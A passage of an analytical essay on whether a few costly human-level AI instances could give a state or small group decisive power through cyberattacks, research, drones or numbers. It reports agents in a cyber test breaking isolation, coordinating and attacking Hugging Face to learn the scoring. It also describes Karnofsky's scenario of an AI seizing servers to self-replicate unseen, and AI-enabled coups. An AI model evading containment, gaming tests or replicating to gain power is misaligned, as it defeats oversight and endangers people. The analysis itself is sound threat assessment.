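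Much of the increase may have come from the amount of searching that Anthropic's credits paid for, and Epoch AI says that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE claims that some small models that anyone can download recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it, but the claim is a reason not to attribute the whole increase to Mythos Preview's quality.

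The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this doubt. Its developers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI infers that earlier tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could. If so, curl is close to the last row of Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, where thorough searching leaves an attacker no flaws to exploit. But curl may still have flaws that none of these tools can find.

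The improvement is clearer in writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of that skill, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Writing exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves people from investigating false alarms.

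A software company usually publishes a serious flaw in its own product when it has a fix, but customers stay exposed until they install the fix. The number of reports therefore overstates how much safer the world became in those months. Each published fix can also help attackers work out what was wrong with older versions.

Glasswing shows why defenders benefit more than attackers from having many instances. Defenders want to find every serious flaw in a huge amount of code, which many instances can search in parallel, whereas an attacker may need only one usable flaw that the search missed. If exceptional instances are scarce, the attacker can concentrate them on one important program, while the defenders have to choose which of thousands to check.

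### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were taking part in a test of cyber skills and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

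Unlike AISI's simulations, this was an attack on a real company. It involved 700 agents, but that does not show how many were necessary. If each agent had an independent 0.5% chance of finding a way in, at least one of the 700 would succeed 97% of the time, while a group of ten would succeed only 5% of the time. If each instead had a 50% chance, ten would almost certainly have been enough.

The messages make it harder to separate the effect of the number of agents from the effect of their quality. One agent could have made the crucial discovery and told the rest, or hundreds could each have contributed a small piece when no single agent would have found them all. If the agents were copies of one model, their attempts may also have been far from independent. A better test would repeat the attack in a simulation, first with ten agents and then with ten agents that had the same total computing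 power as the 700.

The incident is evidence that many agents can cause serious harm, including harm their owner did not intend, but it is weak evidence that a few would have failed.

### Stuxnet and the limits of sabotage

Stuxnet is the best example of a small team using software to damage a state's most important project. The program, which Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked the Iranian nuclear facility at Natanz by changing the speed of its uranium-enriching centrifuges. It used four zero-days in Windows. The security company Symantec estimated that a core team of five to ten people spent about six months developing it, not counting testers and managers. A few human-level instances might have been able to do much of that work.

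But the attackers needed much more than good programmers. They had to know which equipment the plant used and how it was arranged, and the *New York Times* reported that they tested the program on real centrifuges. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so someone probably carried the program in on a USB drive. Two powerful states could obtain the information, test equipment and physical access, but a small group with ten AI instances would have struggled to.

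Stuxnet probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. American officials estimated that the attack had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, though some outside experts thought the delay was much shorter. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, after which Iran knew what to look for. Israel and the United States attacked Natanz again in June 2025, using bombs.

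Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine also show how quickly a society can recover. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but engineers restored it within hours by operating the switches manually. When Russia invaded in February 2022, its hackers disabled many of the satellite modems that Ukraine's forces used to communicate. Russia still failed to capture Kyiv and went on to rely mainly on missiles, artillery and soldiers.

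Lohn cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as some support for the view that cyberattacks offer less to an aggressor than people had believed, but he also cites a suggestion that Russia's hackers had too little time to prepare. If that was the problem, AI instances that could prepare an attack in days instead of months would make cyber operations much more useful in a war. He adds that cyber weapons were developed while the major powers wanted to avoid escalation, so their modest record may partly reflect restraint.

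Better preparation would not make a cyberattack's effects permanent. Suppose an attacker has six zero-days, and each disrupts the enemy's communications for a week before defenders block it. The attacker could use them one after another to get six weeks of disruption. An army that is ready to invade might win a war in that time, but an attacker without an army would only have disrupted and angered the enemy. A cyberattack that disabled a rival's nuclear command would matter far more, but defenders can keep their most dangerous systems disconnected from the internet.

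Espionage can have longer-lasting effects, because a victim cannot take back stolen information. A few instances could steal weapon designs, diplomatic messages or a rival's AI models, and their owner would need few people to make use of the most valuable items. These advantages would be large but not decisive, unless the stolen material led to something that was. For a small group, the most important use might be stealing money or computing power, since either would let it run more instances.

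An attacker might also gain time by hiding its identity. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played senior American officials facing a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Such confusion could delay retaliation, but an attacker that wants to dominate other states eventually has to tell them whom to obey. A small group that did so would have only its cyber weapons to protect it from the armed forces of the states it had attacked.

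## Could a few instances win through research?

Some scientific discoveries have changed the military balance, and a few of the most important came from very small groups. A few AI instances might make a discovery that is itself a strategic asset, such as a way to break a widely used code or track submarines. They might also find ways to run AI more cheaply, which would let their owner run thousands of instances instead of ten.

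### Discoveries that are valuable in themselves

Much of the world's encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers multiplied to make a public key. No existing computer can find them for the key sizes in common use, but checking a proposed answer takes a single multiplication. If an instance discovered a fast way to find the primes, its owner could confirm the discovery within minutes, without a laboratory or outside experts. But nobody has proved that a fast method for ordinary computers exists, so the instance might be searching for one that doesn't.

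Generous and colleagues' cost estimates favour making huge numbers of attempts at such problems, but they admit that no theory predicts what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer could discover. They want the United States to find out by trying. As far as they knew in November 2025, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they note that a rival would keep such a breakthrough secret.

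AI has already produced sudden advances in civilian science. Between 1994 and 2016, researchers' accuracy in predicting the structure of the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. Generous and colleagues calculate that at this rate it would have taken until the 2070s to match AlphaFold, an AI system that Google DeepMind built for the task. Another system identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, equal to 160 years of discoveries at the previous rate of about 2,500 a year. Both systems were specialised models, so they show that a hard problem can be solved quickly, but not that a general human-level instance could solve one. Turning a list of compounds into better tank armour would also take much more work.

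### From a discovery to a weapon

A codebreaking method is nearly ready to use as soon as someone finds it, because its owner can write a program and run it on messages already intercepted. A new way to detect submarines needs much more work before it is ready to use.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes how AI might help detect vessels at sea. Sensors made with superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, can detect the tiny magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes. They would be easier to use at sea if they worked at higher temperatures. AI shows promise in the search for suitable materials, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

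If an instance proposed such a material, a laboratory would have to make and test a sample. Engineers would then have to build a sensor that worked in the ocean, factories would have to mass-produce it, and a navy would have to install the sensors and learn to use them. Suppose the research would normally take five years, testing two, and manufacture and installation another five. If the instances cut the research to a month, the project would still take just over seven years instead of twelve.

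Manufacture alone can take eleven years. Construction of the first Columbia-class boat, the newest type of American ballistic missile submarine, began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. A perfect design on the first day would not have shortened this unless it was also easier to build. Generous and colleagues add that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Sensors might take less time than submarines or warheads, but they would still need factories and sea trials.

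Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at the old rate. The whole field, including tests at sea, would have to speed up for a decade, which is far more than a few instances solving one problem.

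Slow manufacturing also affects the victim. If an undersea sensor suddenly made a state's submarines easy to find, the state could not replace them in a year or two. Britain would be in the greatest danger because it keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, while the United States and Russia also have land-based missiles and bombers.

A major power could afford to make the discovery. The US Defense Department's budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion in 2025, and running ten instances all year at Ord's illustrative $10,000 an hour would cost about 0.6% of that. The instances might also be easier to hide than the Manhattan Project's laboratories and plants. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether AI could make significant discoveries inside a data centre while giving outsiders little to observe. A codebreaking method could stay hidden there until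 its owner used it, but a submarine sensor would have to go to sea, where outsiders might observe it.

### What a few hundred dollars can discover

Mathematics offers unusually good data on concentrated effort, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to manufacture anything. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered important and difficult. Each AI model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. It had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

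GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. One solution took 15 hours and cost $218, and the other took 16 hours and cost $247. Human mathematicians had not found either solution, and Astra found them for about $15 an hour, far less than Ord's $10,000. This supports the idea that one instance can solve an important problem, but it doesn't suggest that the instance must be expensive.

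Epoch AI then made more attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The original run had solved two for roughly $20,000, or $10,000 each. The successful attempts together cost less than $6,000, so nearly all the money went to failed attempts.

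Astra's results depended heavily on the problem. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, while all 172 attempts at other problems failed. Only three problems gave mixed results. This is what one would expect if copies of the same model tended to succeed or fail together. If so, a few attempts would reveal most of what the model could do.

But Epoch AI tried most of the unsolved problems only two to five times, which is too few to rule out a small chance of success. If each of the 172 failed attempts had an independent 1% chance of success, there would still be an 18% chance that all of them failed. At that rate, 300 attempts on one problem would have a 95% chance of solving it. They would cost about $345,000 at the average price of Epoch AI's attempts, which a state that wants to read a rival's messages could easily afford. On such a problem, the owner of many cheap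 instances might do better than the owner of a few expensive ones.

The scores may understate the models' ability to discover proofs, because translating a proof into Lean can be harder than finding it. When people formalised an 18-page proof from an earlier OpenAI model, the formal version was 1.2 million lines of code.

Mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI noted in September that AI companies disclose little about how they obtain their most impressive results. Without knowing the number and cost of the attempts, we cannot tell whether a few long efforts or many short ones produced the proofs.

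The evidence is more mixed for research whose results are harder for a computer to check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of how well AI does AI research. Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI's research ideas earned high ratings relative to those of humans. Trehan and Chopra (2026) found that AI had a range of weaknesses, both in coming up with good ideas and in carrying ideas out. A high rating does not show that an idea would work, so there is reason to expect more from a few instances working on codes than from a few deciding which new weapon a state should develop.

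### Turning ten instances into thousands

An owner who can run only a few instances could use them to make AI cheaper through research. If they found a more efficient way to run the model, the same chips could run more instances, which could then find further efficiency gains.

A single discovery might be enough for a few instances to win. Suppose instances are scarce because each uses a hundred times the normal inference compute. If they made AlphaGo Zero's training method work for language models, a successor could match them with normal inference compute, and the same chips would run a thousand instances instead of ten. Ord has doubts about the method, but a few instances could reasonably make it their first project.

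Experts disagree about what would happen if the cycle continued. According to *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers expect AI that does its own research to improve very rapidly, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, call a runaway cycle driven by better software, without more chips, a "software intelligence explosion". Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 paper for Forethought that such an explosion was plausible. History alone does not support this, because past software improvements have not sped up further improvements enough to start such a cycle. Their argument depends on what changes when the software itself starts doing the research.

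### When the cycle speeds up

Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips:

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The letter *a* is the direct effect of greater efficiency on the speed of further improvements, and it is below 1 if improvements become harder to find. The letter *c* is the effect of greater efficiency on the AI's capability, and *b* is the effect of greater capability on the speed of further improvements.

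The total has to exceed 1 because the improvements must grow faster than efficiency. If efficiency doubles but the monthly improvement grows by only 50%, progress slows because each month's gain is a smaller percentage of efficiency than before.

Cunningham and colleagues measure efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. For someone with only a few instances, a more useful measure is how many instances the available chips can run. A 1% rise in efficiency then means 1% more instances, so *c* is 1 and the condition becomes *a* + *b* > 1. Here *b* measures how much more instances speed up research.

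Suppose ten instances do all the research, *a* is 0.5, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If *b* is 0.7, *a* + *b* is 1.2, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If *b* is 0.3, *a* + *b* is 0.8, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

| Instances on the same chips | Time taken if the cycle speeds up (*a* + *b* = 1.2) | Time taken if it fades (*a* + *b* = 0.8) |
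|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 80 | 16 months | 21 months |
| 320 | 23 months | 40 months |
| 1,280 | 29 months | 66 months |

Growing from ten instances to more than a thousand takes the owner over five years if the cycle fades and under two and a half if it doesn't. That difference could matter a great deal in a race, but instances stop being scarce in both cases. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that a few instances can become many than the claim that they would set off an explosion.

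The example leaves out human researchers. Ten instances at human speed do the work of 42 people, so at a company with 1,000 human researchers they would provide only 4% of the effort. Doubling their number would increase the total by 4%, far too little to keep the cycle going. People would do most of the work of making instances cheaper until there were about 320 instances, which would take about five doublings.

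A leading developer could probably run many more instances soon in any case. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training efficiency triples every year and the number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold. If running costs fell as quickly as training costs, and the developer's stock of chips grew as fast as the total, ten instances would become about 100 after a year and almost 10,000 after three. The developer might also raise money to buy chips faster, and the instances could help by impressing investors, who provide most AI companies' budgets. A small group with a fixed number of chips and no investors would depend much more on what its own instances discovered.

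### How close current AI is

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated whether today's AI meets the condition. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Judging by past models, a gain of about 15% in efficiency adds one point to this score. If efficiency rises in proportion to research effort, as the available estimates suggest it has, the acceleration would sustain itself only if one extra point made research at least 15% more productive.

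The evidence suggests a gain of less than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a survey for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that estimate, but even if it were right, the gain would be about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made staff more than nine times as productive.

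The figure is probably rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company probably wouldn't make such a change unless it thought the agents were becoming much more useful. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors discuss several things that might make an acceleration fade, but they find none of the evidence overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

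This estimate is about better models, and more copies of the same model might help less. Ten instances that each became twice as good at research could be more useful than twenty of the old ones, especially if the twenty tended to produce the same ideas.

### Why more researchers may not help much

Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the rate of progress, because some repeat one another's work and others have to wait for results. Anthropic thought its staff would have to become roughly 40 times as productive, ten times the gain they had reported, before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. If each doubling of researchers' speed has the same proportional effect, one doubling would make progress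 14% faster on Anthropic's estimate and 35% faster on Redwood Research's. Doubling the number of researchers would probably help less than doubling their speed, because a larger team needs more coordination.

AI agents might also make the easy improvements quickly and then make little further progress. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, where the easy improvements are the low-hanging fruit.

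A METR experiment is consistent with this. Participants in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours and cost about $2,500. It then let six AI models work on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a speedup of about 4%. The estimate for people is very uncertain, partly because most of the contestants' time went into ideas that failed.

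Some improvements have a ceiling. If the low-level programs that run a model use the chips at 50% efficiency, perfecting them could turn ten instances into twenty at most. Bottlenecks can also limit progress. If two processes each account for half the cost of running an instance and AI can improve only one of them, making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it free cuts the total by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

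### Chips for thinking and chips for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training models, and this takes a large share of a developer's computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

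This is the most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion. If research needs both experiments and researchers, a million instances with no chips to test their ideas on would get little done. The need for experiments also makes scarcity worse, because each expensive instance uses chips that could be running experiments.

Suppose an owner's chips could run ten instances or ten experiments, and research output is proportional to the square root of the number of instances times the number of experiments. Output is highest with five of each, which is only half as many instances as the chips could run. If each instance then needs half as much compute, the same chips can run ten instances alongside the five experiments, but output rises by only 41%. In the earlier example of a cycle that speeds up, halving the effect of extra instances would reduce *b* from 0.7 to 0.35 and the total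 from 1.2 to 0.85, so the cycle would fade instead of speeding up. Some discoveries would also reduce the compute that experiments need, which would offset part of this loss.

A shortage of experiments can also make a few excellent instances more valuable. If better judgement about which experiments to run raises the share that produce useful results from 10% to 20%, research output doubles without extra chips. A few instances might be enough to make those choices. Anthropic tested Claude against human researchers on decisions about AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. These are Anthropic's own figures, and choosing well between two options does not show that a model could direct a whole programme of research.

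Even a successful cycle might produce instances with narrow abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could accelerate on tasks that are easy to check, such as optimising code, but be slower on messier ones. An owner might turn ten instances into ten thousand and find them very good at making AI cheaper but no better than before at strategy or at developing a submarine sensor.

### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

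The companies closest to automating AI research use many instances rather than a few. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

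Anthropic produced these figures itself. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which could allow an independent check.

Anthropic may not need as many agents as it uses. Agents are cheap enough for the company to give them routine jobs that it would never give a scarce instance, and a small number of them might be making most of the important discoveries. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude also generates code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck. A few instances would be less likely to overwhelm the reviewers, who could then examine each result more carefully.

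However, much AI research consists of writing code, running tests and fixing errors, which are easy to divide among many agents. If each instance needed 10,000 times as much computing power, the chips that run Anthropic's 30,000 agents could run only three. To make AI cheaper as quickly as the 30,000 do, those three would have to find improvements that the larger group missed, and they would still need people or cheaper models to do the routine work.

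## Does strategic power depend on mass deployment?

On one view, a country's strength depends much more on how widely it uses AI than on the quality of its best few instances. Armies and economies consist of millions of people and machines, and a tool that only ten of them can use leaves the rest unchanged.

Mitre put this possibility second on his list of problems for the US Senate, after the sudden "wonder weapon". He warned of a systemic shift in the balance of power as militaries adopt advanced AI at scale. Such adoption could change the contests between hiding and finding, between precision and mass, and between centralised and decentralised command. For example, better AI might greatly improve a navy's search for submarines if it were on every ship, aircraft and sensor, but would hardly help on a single ship.

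Mitre expects allies and rivals to adopt AI too, so a systemic shift could leave nobody ahead. To gain from it, a state has to adopt AI faster or use it better than its rivals. That is difficult even for the United States, which has many of the leading AI companies. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks.

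### Spreading a technology through an economy

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar case about economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, through all its industries. This spread takes decades and depends on having many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs. Many scholars have instead thought that a country rises by dominating the newest industries.

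A small productivity gain for many workers can raise output more than a large gain for a few. If an invention makes 1% of a country's workers ten times as productive, total output rises by 9%. If another makes half the workers 30% more productive, output rises by 15%.

One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemistry, and by 1914 its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools for cutting and shaping metal parts from gunmaking to industries such as sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Much of the best science was still European, but America trained large numbers of mechanical engineers.

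But the United States had other advantages, including more than twice Britain's population by 1913 and abundant land, coal and iron. Population cannot explain why each American worker produced more, but cheap resources might. A few historical cases are not enough to separate these causes.

Ding's theory is about economic leadership over decades, so it is a poor guide to sudden military gains. The United States got the atomic bomb first by concentrating on one secret project, although it could afford the project because its economy was so large. Advanced AI might also spread faster than machine tools did, since it could do some of the adapting that once required human engineers. Spreading it through the economy would take a great many instances, because every factory and office would need some.

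### When numbers beat quality

During the First World War the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a mathematical argument for large numbers. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) gives his equations for two armies that aim at each other:

*R*′ = −*gG*

*G*′ = −*rR*

*R* and *G* are the sizes of the red and green armies, *R*′ and *G*′ are their rates of change, and *r* and *g* are the fighting abilities of a single red or green unit. Each army loses units at a rate that depends on the number and fighting ability of the enemy's units. It follows that *rR*² − *gG*² stays constant throughout the battle, so the army with the higher value of fighting ability times the square of its size wins. Size is squared because a larger army fires more shots and the enemy must also destroy more units to defeat it.

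Under this square law, ten units need 100 times the quality to match 100 units. If quality is equal, the 100 units destroy all ten and lose less than one.

Burdette and six colleagues at RAND applied this reasoning to AI-controlled weapons in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, they think quantity could gain a significant edge over quality as uncrewed systems become cheaper and more capable. They still expect the most sophisticated weapons to have important roles.

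ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes an example from the RAND report in which Germany's Me 262 jet fighter was roughly nine times as lethal in 1945 as America's propeller-driven P-51D Mustang. The square law implies that a force of Mustangs three times as large could still match the Me 262s. The RAND researchers suggest that nine to one is about the largest quality advantage a state can expect over a sophisticated opponent.

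In a modern version of the contest, 950 cheap autonomous aircraft fight 300 that are each nine times as lethal. Multiplying lethality by the square of each side's numbers gives the cheap force a strength of 902,500 against 810,000, so it wins with about 300 aircraft left. The RAND researchers estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic one. At that ratio, the 950 aircraft would cost about a third less than the 300. If both sides spent the same amount, each expensive aircraft would need to be 22 times as lethal as a cheap one for the two forces to be equally strong.

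The square law applies only when all the units can fight at once, aim at the enemy and switch to a new target after destroying one. It also assumes that neither side receives reinforcements. In a mountain pass where only ten of 100 soldiers can fight at a time, the other 90 add much less. For unaimed fire, such as shelling a wide area, strength is quality times numbers, not numbers squared, so ten units need only ten times the quality to match 100. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that the equations have fitted some historical battles poorly because chance plays a large part in combat.

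### Surprise attacks and sabotage

A surprise attack violates the square law's assumptions, because one side does much of its damage before the other can shoot back. Suppose ten raiders destroy 95 of 100 equally good aircraft on the ground. They then face only five, and the square law favours them by 10² to 5², or four to one. The law is even less useful for sabotage, in which the two sides may never exchange fire. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges that could not fight back, so the number of people who wrote it had little to do with the number of machines it destroyed.

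Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, contrasts Lanchester's model with one by Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, for missiles and other weapons that arrive in salvos. In simplified form, Hughes's equation is:

ships lost = (missiles that arrive − missiles the defenders stop) / hits needed to disable a ship

Suppose five small boats fire eight missiles each at ten warships. Each warship can stop three missiles, and one hit disables it. The warships stop 30 of the 40 missiles, and the remaining ten could disable the entire fleet. If the boats had fired six missiles each, none would have got through. A weaker fleet can therefore win if it strikes first and has enough missiles to overwhelm the defences.

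Hughes set out to argue that the navy should concentrate its strength in fewer, more capable ships, but his own model led him to the opposite conclusion. His work supports the value of surprise, but also that of having many dispersed launchers.

Ukraine achieved this kind of surprise in June 2025, when it smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and launched them at bombers on airfields thousands of kilometres apart. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that the drones hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten. The operation reportedly took about 18 months to prepare, and a few good AI planners might have shortened that. But Russia went on bombing Ukraine, and the attack gave it a reason to protect its airfields better.

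### Four million drones a year

The rest of the war in Ukraine is better evidence that numbers matter. Davis reports that Ukraine, with the world's 57th largest economy, can afford to make four million drones a year, or about 333,000 a month. The United States makes 50,000 of its standard 155 mm artillery shells a month. According to The Week's *A killer robot revolution*, drones inflict up to 90% of Russia's casualties and have helped Ukraine fight a larger military to a deadlock.

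Many of these drones carry a camera, which a pilot uses to fly the drone into its target. Davis calculates that more than 130 of them cost as much as one American Javelin anti-tank missile. Even if only one in ten succeeds, the same money buys 13 successful attacks instead of at most one.

Iran has used cheap drones against the United States in a similar way. The Week reports that its Shahed-136 drones cost about $35,000 each, while the interceptors American forces have fired at them cost $4 million to $12 million each, or 114 to 343 times as much. American forces shot down most of the drones but badly depleted their stocks of interceptors. America's lead in AI models did not prevent this, although nobody has tested what a human-level AI strategist would have done differently.

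The AI in most drones is far below human level. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine is deploying models about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. These smaller models run on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip. The paper also describes a Chinese image dataset for training a model to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

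Gupta and Reddie criticise the idea that a model's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into training it. They want governments to judge AI systems by what the systems can do in practice. Their examples suggest that a state with one superb general model could lose to a rival that has adequate small models in large numbers of weapons, though they do not discuss how many human-level instances a state needs.

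Powerful models are hard to put in cheap drones. Davis estimates that a drone carrying an H100 (an earlier Nvidia data-centre chip) and a spare battery would have enough power for only about ten seconds of computing. A distant instance could control the drone by radio, but the enemy can jam the signal. Ukraine has dealt with jamming by installing software that locks on to the target in the camera's picture and guides the drone for the last part of its flight. This requires a copy of the software on every drone.

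A few human-level instances might still design better drone software for Ukraine. Ukraine could then copy it to millions of drones at almost no cost, without needing a human-level instance for each one. It would need factories to make the drones, though, and Russia could study the software on any drone it captured intact.

Large numbers of drones have not given Ukraine a decisive advantage, partly because Russia also makes drones and adapts to Ukraine's. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* warns that American superiority could erode in a long war if rivals adopt autonomous systems and mass-produce weapons faster. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*. They think large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems could let the United States deter or defeat a major power that has larger forces. In both cases, industry has to keep replacing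 what the enemy destroys.

Good ideas about how to use weapons remain valuable even when weapons are plentiful. Jensen (2026) argues in *The Art of Swarming* that drone swarms can make attacks practical again on battlefields where gathering troops has become deadly, but only with a clear operational concept. A few AI instances might develop that concept, but they could not provide the drones needed to carry it out.

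### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes an extreme version of the argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He argues that human-level AIs could defeat humanity if they became very numerous and acted together, even if they were no smarter than people. He is concerned with AIs that turn against people, but his estimate of their number also applies to AIs that obey an owner.

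The calculation divides the computing power needed to train the first such AI by the amount needed to run it:

10<sup>30</sup> operations / 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used to train a human-level AI could run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. Karnofsky notes that several hundred million copies would equal roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population and outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to one. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run AI more cheaply, so their number could keep growing.

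Both inputs are rough. Karnofsky adapted them from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and his figure for running the AI is a tenth of her central estimate. Using her estimate and leaving the other input unchanged would reduce the total to about 30 million copies, which is still an enormous workforce. Amodei estimates millions of copies, a figure he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*, running at up to 100 times human speed. At that top speed, three million copies would do as much work as 300 million at human speed.

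Higher inference costs could make the population far smaller. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power, Karnofsky's 300 million would become three million, still more than twice the number of people on active duty in the US armed forces. At 100,000 times, there would be 3,000, fewer than half the staff of GCHQ. At 30 million times, there would be only ten. AIs could therefore still outnumber their opponents after a moderate rise in costs, but not after an extreme one.

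Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run only a few human-level AIs and leave most computing power for other uses. He describes this world with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then recruit human allies and earn money to rent more servers. It could eventually have a huge number of copies, while outsiders saw only some people renting servers to trade on financial markets.

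Whether an AI could use stolen servers to make many more copies of itself depends on why there were so few to begin with. It could do so quickly if copies were cheap and people had chosen to run only a few, but if each copy was very expensive to run, the same servers might not be enough for even one more. At Ord's illustrative price, each copy would also have to earn about $88 million a year to pay for itself. The AI would therefore have to make itself cheaper to run before it could multiply this way.

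Karnofsky assumes that AIs belonging to different companies and governments coordinate against humans, so he dismisses the objection that they would keep one another in check. An owner who wants to dominate other states cannot assume such coordination. A large AI population provides no advantage over rivals who have similar numbers of AIs working for them.

### Seizing power inside a state

Taking over one country requires far fewer supporters than conquering the world. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could help someone do it. Plotters have always needed the cooperation of people who can refuse. The leaders of the Soviet coup of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

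The paper warns that AI systems loyal to one leader could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal might stop a coup. If a new regime needed 50,000 guards, police and officials, and each instance did the work of 4.2 people, replacing them all would take about 12,000 instances, plus robots for the physical work. At $10,000 an hour each, the instances would cost about $1 trillion a year, so a regime would need much cheaper AI to replace that many people.

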